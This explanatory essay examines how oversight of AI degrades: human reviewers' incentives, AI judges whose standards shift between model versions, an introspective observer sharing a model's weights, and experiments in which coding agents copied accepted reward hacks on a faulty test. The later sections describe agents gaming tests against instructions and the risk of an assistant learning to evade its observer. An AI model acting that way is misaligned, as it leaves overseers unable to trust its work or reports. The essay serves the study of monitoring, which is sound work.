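Naming someone as an overseer doesn't ensure that they will exercise judgement. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the law can guarantee only the chance to intervene, not the ability to tell when intervention is needed. That ability depends on practice, which people get less of as AI takes over the work. The article recommends testing whether overseers can actually overrule a system, and having them regularly do the work without AI.

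Effort also affects whether people object. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving a model takes one click and objecting takes a ten-page memo, the named person has a reason to approve. Requiring a written explanation for either decision would make the effort more equal.

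Pay can't easily solve the problem when failures are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI gets more reliable. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $1 worth of effort, and the reviewer loses a bonus only if a harmful action gets through. If one action in 100 is harmful, the bonus must exceed $100 to make checking worthwhile. If one in 10,000 is harmful, it must exceed $10,000. A developer can reduce this problem by planting errors, so there is more to catch, and rewarding reviewers who find them. But reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, and an obvious planted error doesn't test whether they would notice a slow change.

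Another option is to replace the reviewer from time to time. Yu, Jia and colleagues recommend rotating the people who review agents' code, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation to protect reviewers' attention. A new reviewer is less used to approving things but may take the current model as normal, which is a serious drawback when drift is slow. Pauly's baseline shifted from one scientist to the next in this way. Before seeing how the current model behaves, new reviewers could score version 0's transcripts and read the reasons for every past change to the limits.

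## What changes when the observers are AI systems?

A developer that uses AI models as reviewers replaces them every time it switches to a newer model. AI models already do much of the reviewing. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's search for security incidents, and AI judges scored the answers in several of the experiments described so far.

AI models are also taking over some of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of their research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success depended heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of tasks that involved writing complex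 code for running models.

The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it isn't AI's share of all research at the company. In September, OpenAI's research organisation also ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they discovered.

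### A new generation every two months

Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A team that always used the newest Opus as its judge would have changed judges four times in about seven months. Four handovers between fisheries scientists with 30-year careers would take 120 years.

A new AI judge could take the present as normal, as Pauly's young scientists did. Its standards come from its training, which may include text by recent models and ratings from people used to those models. If a developer uses the same new version as both the judge and the model being judged, one round of training can change both. For example, it might make the model flatter users more and make the judge less likely to count flattery as a fault. In the fisheries, whatever reduced the stock did not directly affect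 the scientists' judgment in this way.

In other ways, AI judges are easier to hold steady than people. If the developer starts a fresh session for each transcript, the judge can't get used to what it has just read, so personal amnesia has no obvious way to arise within a single version. The developer can also preserve an old judge and use it to score transcripts written years later, under the same conditions as any other rerun, whereas a scientist who retired in 1960 can't assess today's catch by the standards of 1930.

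### Two judges and two models

Suppose a developer collects 100 answers from an old model and 100 from a new one. An old judge and a new judge each count the flattering answers in both sets:

| | Old model | New model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| New judge | 12 | 22 | 10 |

As in the earlier rescoring example, the developer's files would normally contain only one score from each judge, here 20 and 22, for an apparent rise of 2. The full table shows that the model gave 10 more flattering answers, while the new judge counted 8 fewer than the old judge did in the same answers.

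Rescoring the old transcripts would be enough to find the rise of 10 here. Preserving an AI judge also lets developers get the old judge's score for the new model, which they can rarely get from people. That score matters most when the old and new judges disagree about how much the model changed.

They might disagree because AI judges can favour their own work. Guo cites research from 2024 by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that AI judges prefer text they generated themselves. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, cite a 2025 paper on a similar preference when the judge and the writer are merely related. In the example, suppose each judge also overlooks 5 flattering answers by the model of its own version:

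| | Old model | New model | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| New judge | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Neither judge now measures the true rise of 10, but the average of their two results is correct because favouritism shifts them by equal amounts in opposite directions. Averaging also gives the correct effect of changing judges, which is 8 fewer flattering answers. The new judge counts 3 fewer from the old model and 13 fewer from the new one. A developer that only rescored the old transcripts with the new judge would have measured half the true rise.

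The average is right only if both judges favour their own version equally. If only the new judge does, the old judge will find a rise of 10 and the new one a rise of 5, and the average of 7.5 will be too low. The four scores aren't enough to tell which judge is biased, so people need to read the answers that one judge counted and the other didn't. The second table might have 26 such answers among its 200.

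Small samples can also make two judges seem to disagree about the change. With 13 disputed answers in each set, chance would typically produce a gap of about 5 points between the two rises (the square root of 13 + 13). With 1,000 answers from each model and the same rate of disputes, the chance gap would be about 1.6 points, so a real gap of 10 points would be obvious.

### What happened when new judges took over

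To measure how much changing the judge can affect ratings, Guo had 20 AI models review papers submitted to the ICLR conference, using the official form. Guo counted a rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 as support for acceptance. On the same 183 randomly drawn papers, Claude Opus 4.6 supported 62% and Opus 5.5 supported 10%. Opus 4.6 had also supported every paper that Opus 5.5 supported. Two versions of Google's Gemini differed by a similar amount, supporting 68% and 15% of 60 papers.

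Ordinary inconsistency can't explain gaps this large. When Guo reran the same version on about 24 papers, its verdict changed on between one and five of them. Clearer instructions didn't close the gap either. When told that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked to rate accordingly, Opus 4.6 supported 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 supported 12%.

The two Opus versions ranked the papers more similarly than they rated them. Their rankings of 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeated runs of a single version. Chatbot Arena's voters similarly became harder to satisfy without changing how they chose between two answers. Such a change would most impair an alarm with a fixed threshold. A rule flagging every paper rated below 3 would have flagged 4 of 22 papers with Opus 4.6 as the judge and 21 of 24 with Opus 5.5.

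Guo also ran a two-by-two experiment to find out where the difference came from. Each version wrote critiques of the same 79 papers. Guo removed the scores and recommendations from the critiques, then had both versions rate every paper from each critique alone. The newer version's critiques lowered support for acceptance by 35 points, averaged over the two scorers. The drop was just as large when an outside model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did the scoring, so it didn't depend on either version scoring its own work.

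The newer critiques listed more faults, with a median of 27 per paper compared with 12 in the older ones. GPT-6.1 Sol judged that the paper's text supported 83% of the newer version's criticisms and 87% of the older version's. Opus 5.5 therefore seems to have noticed more real weaknesses, as well as weighing them differently. Likewise, if a developer counts more flattery after changing the judge, the new judge may be better at detecting it while the model being tested has stayed the same.

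The effect of changing only the scorer depended on what the scorer was given. Given only the critique, Opus 5.5 was 14 points more likely than Opus 4.6 to support a paper. In a smaller test where both were also given the paper, Opus 5.5 was 14 points less likely to support it. So a developer can't measure a judge's leniency on one task and subtract it from the scores on another.

These are judgments of research papers, and judges of honesty or safety may behave differently. The newer versions were also stricter, the opposite of what Pauly feared. Zhang and Yang found no general direction when they compared three pairs of open-weight judges on research proposals:

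| Change of judge | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Part beyond ordinary rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, which could be chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The average for Gemma hardly moved, but the new judge chose a very different set of proposals. Zhang and Yang explain this with a simple model of how a judge scores an item *x*:

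score = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *z*(*x*) is the judge's view of separate qualities such as soundness and novelty, *w* is the weight it gives each one, and *b* is its general leniency. The function *g* converts the total to a score on the scale. If only *b* changes, the items stay in the same order and the developer can correct the scores, much as in the first table. If *w* changes, some items swap places, and no adjustment to the old scores can recover the new order. If *g* flattens, the judge gives almost everything the same score.

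Qwen changed mostly in how lenient it was overall. Gemma changed mostly in how it ranked the proposals, because the new version was stricter than the old one on the weakest third and more lenient on the strongest third. The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments about each. When Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same extra list of facts about each proposal, the gap between versions barely narrowed.

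Zhang and Yang suggest a trial of about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples before a new judge takes over. If the new judge's scores bunch together, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently from the old judge, the developer should rescore the old material or keep the old judge. If only the leniency differs, an adjustment is enough. Zhang and Yang set the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, then tested them on two other pairs of judges, where the rule gave the right diagnosis.

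### When both judges miss the same fault

A preserved judge may keep the original standard but be too weak to apply it to a more capable model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges of different sizes on pairs of answers designed to mislead them. The smallest picked the better answer 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while a model about 19 times as large did so 68% of the time. An old judge might have similar trouble with a new model's subtler flattery. This evidence is indirect because the paper compared small and large judges on the same answers and did not test old judges on increasingly capable models.

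Yang and colleagues found that newer releases in the MiniMax M2 series weren't reliably better judges either. Asking the same judge several times added little, because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Five votes from the smallest judge raised its accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Combining votes from different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

Agreement between an old and a new judge is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't changed. If neither judge can recognise a new form of flattery, neither row of the table will show a rise in it.

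Human scores provide an outside check on AI judges. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li proposes keeping a fixed set of examples that people have already scored and having the current judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. Changes in the model being monitored can't affect these examples, so if the judge's scores move away from the human ones, the judge has changed. Li tested the method by replacing one version of Gemini with another as the judge, and it correctly identified a change of judge in all 60 runs.

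The method works less well when the model and the judge change together. If both alarms go off at about the same time, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the model unreliable. If a developer released a new model and adopted it as the judge on the same day, the rule could therefore point to the judge even if the model had become worse. Running the old judge alongside the new one for a while would help separate the two changes. The human scores also cover only the examples people chose, so they can't show whether the judge would detect a fault that none of those examples contain.

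### An observer that shares the model's weights

An observer with access to a model's internals might catch things that the model's transcripts don't show. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to build such an observer inside Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The researchers trained the model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role, called the observer, which uses the same weights as the ordinary assistant. For example, after the assistant helps a user with some code, a reviewer could ask the observer whether the assistant lied about running it.

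On five tests of behaviour such as sycophancy and cheating, the observer was better at spotting bad cases than an outside model that read only the transcripts. Given one bad case and one good case, it would rate the bad one as more suspicious about 91% of the time, compared with 83% for the outside model.

The training also changed the assistant, which made some of the training material out of date. The researchers had taught the observer partly with "oversight labels", written answers to questions about particular responses, such as whether the assistant had followed an instruction. After the training, they gave the assistant 60 of the same prompts again and checked the old labels against its new responses. Only 34% of the oversight labels still applied, compared with 70% of the labels that predicted how the assistant would usually respond.

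We can't conclude that training made two thirds of the oversight labels obsolete. Each label described one response, and even an unchanged model would have written something different the second time. The researchers don't report how often the labels fitted fresh responses from the original model, so the effect of training could be much smaller than 34% suggests. Some labels were wrong from the start because they were attached to the wrong response. Others seem to have partly fitted the new responses, since only 16% failed on those of normal length.

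The median length of the assistant's responses to these prompts fell from 462 words to 314, even though the researchers had included training meant to keep its behaviour the same. The old labels had become a poor description of the assistant's responses, but the observer trained on them remained almost as accurate on the changed assistant, falling only from 90.7% to 89.9%.

This kind of observer is hard to fit into the two-by-two design, because the developer can't train the assistant without also changing the observer. The developer could keep a copy of the old version to read the new model's transcripts, but that copy would no longer share the new model's weights. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data but judging from outside, scored only 68% and 65%. An old copy of the same model might do better, though the researchers didn't test this. They also advise against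 training the assistant on the observer's reports, since the assistant might learn to evade the observer.

### Cheating that spread through a shared record

AI agents can change their behaviour without a change of version. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six commercial models. Most used one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was instructed not to write code aimed at the test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task.

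When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could open a file showing code that teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The new norm could spread in these experiments without any agent forgetting the rule, which was in every agent's instructions. It spread because the agents read an accurate record of their teammates' work and copied what they found there. Fisheries scientists, by contrast, neglected old records that could have corrected them.

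Rejecting a cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw one in the record also cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked better if it came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was marked as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of that gap could reflect differences between networks, so the experiments that changed only what an agent saw in the record are stronger evidence that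 exposure caused the copying.

These experiments show a norm shifting within one generation of models, but not from one version to the next. Every agent used a released model with fixed weights. The cheating habit also didn't persist well. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

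The agents that copied were doing the work, not judging it, and the AI reviewer mostly kept to its standard. Vaid didn't test whether a judge would become more lenient after reading a record of lenient verdicts. If it would, giving an AI judge past decisions as precedents could spread a mistake. Starting a fresh session wouldn't prevent this if every new case came with the same precedents.

A cheat could carry over to the next version if the developer trained that version on the agents' work that had passed the automatic check. Vaid leaves open whether this would cause lasting misalignment.
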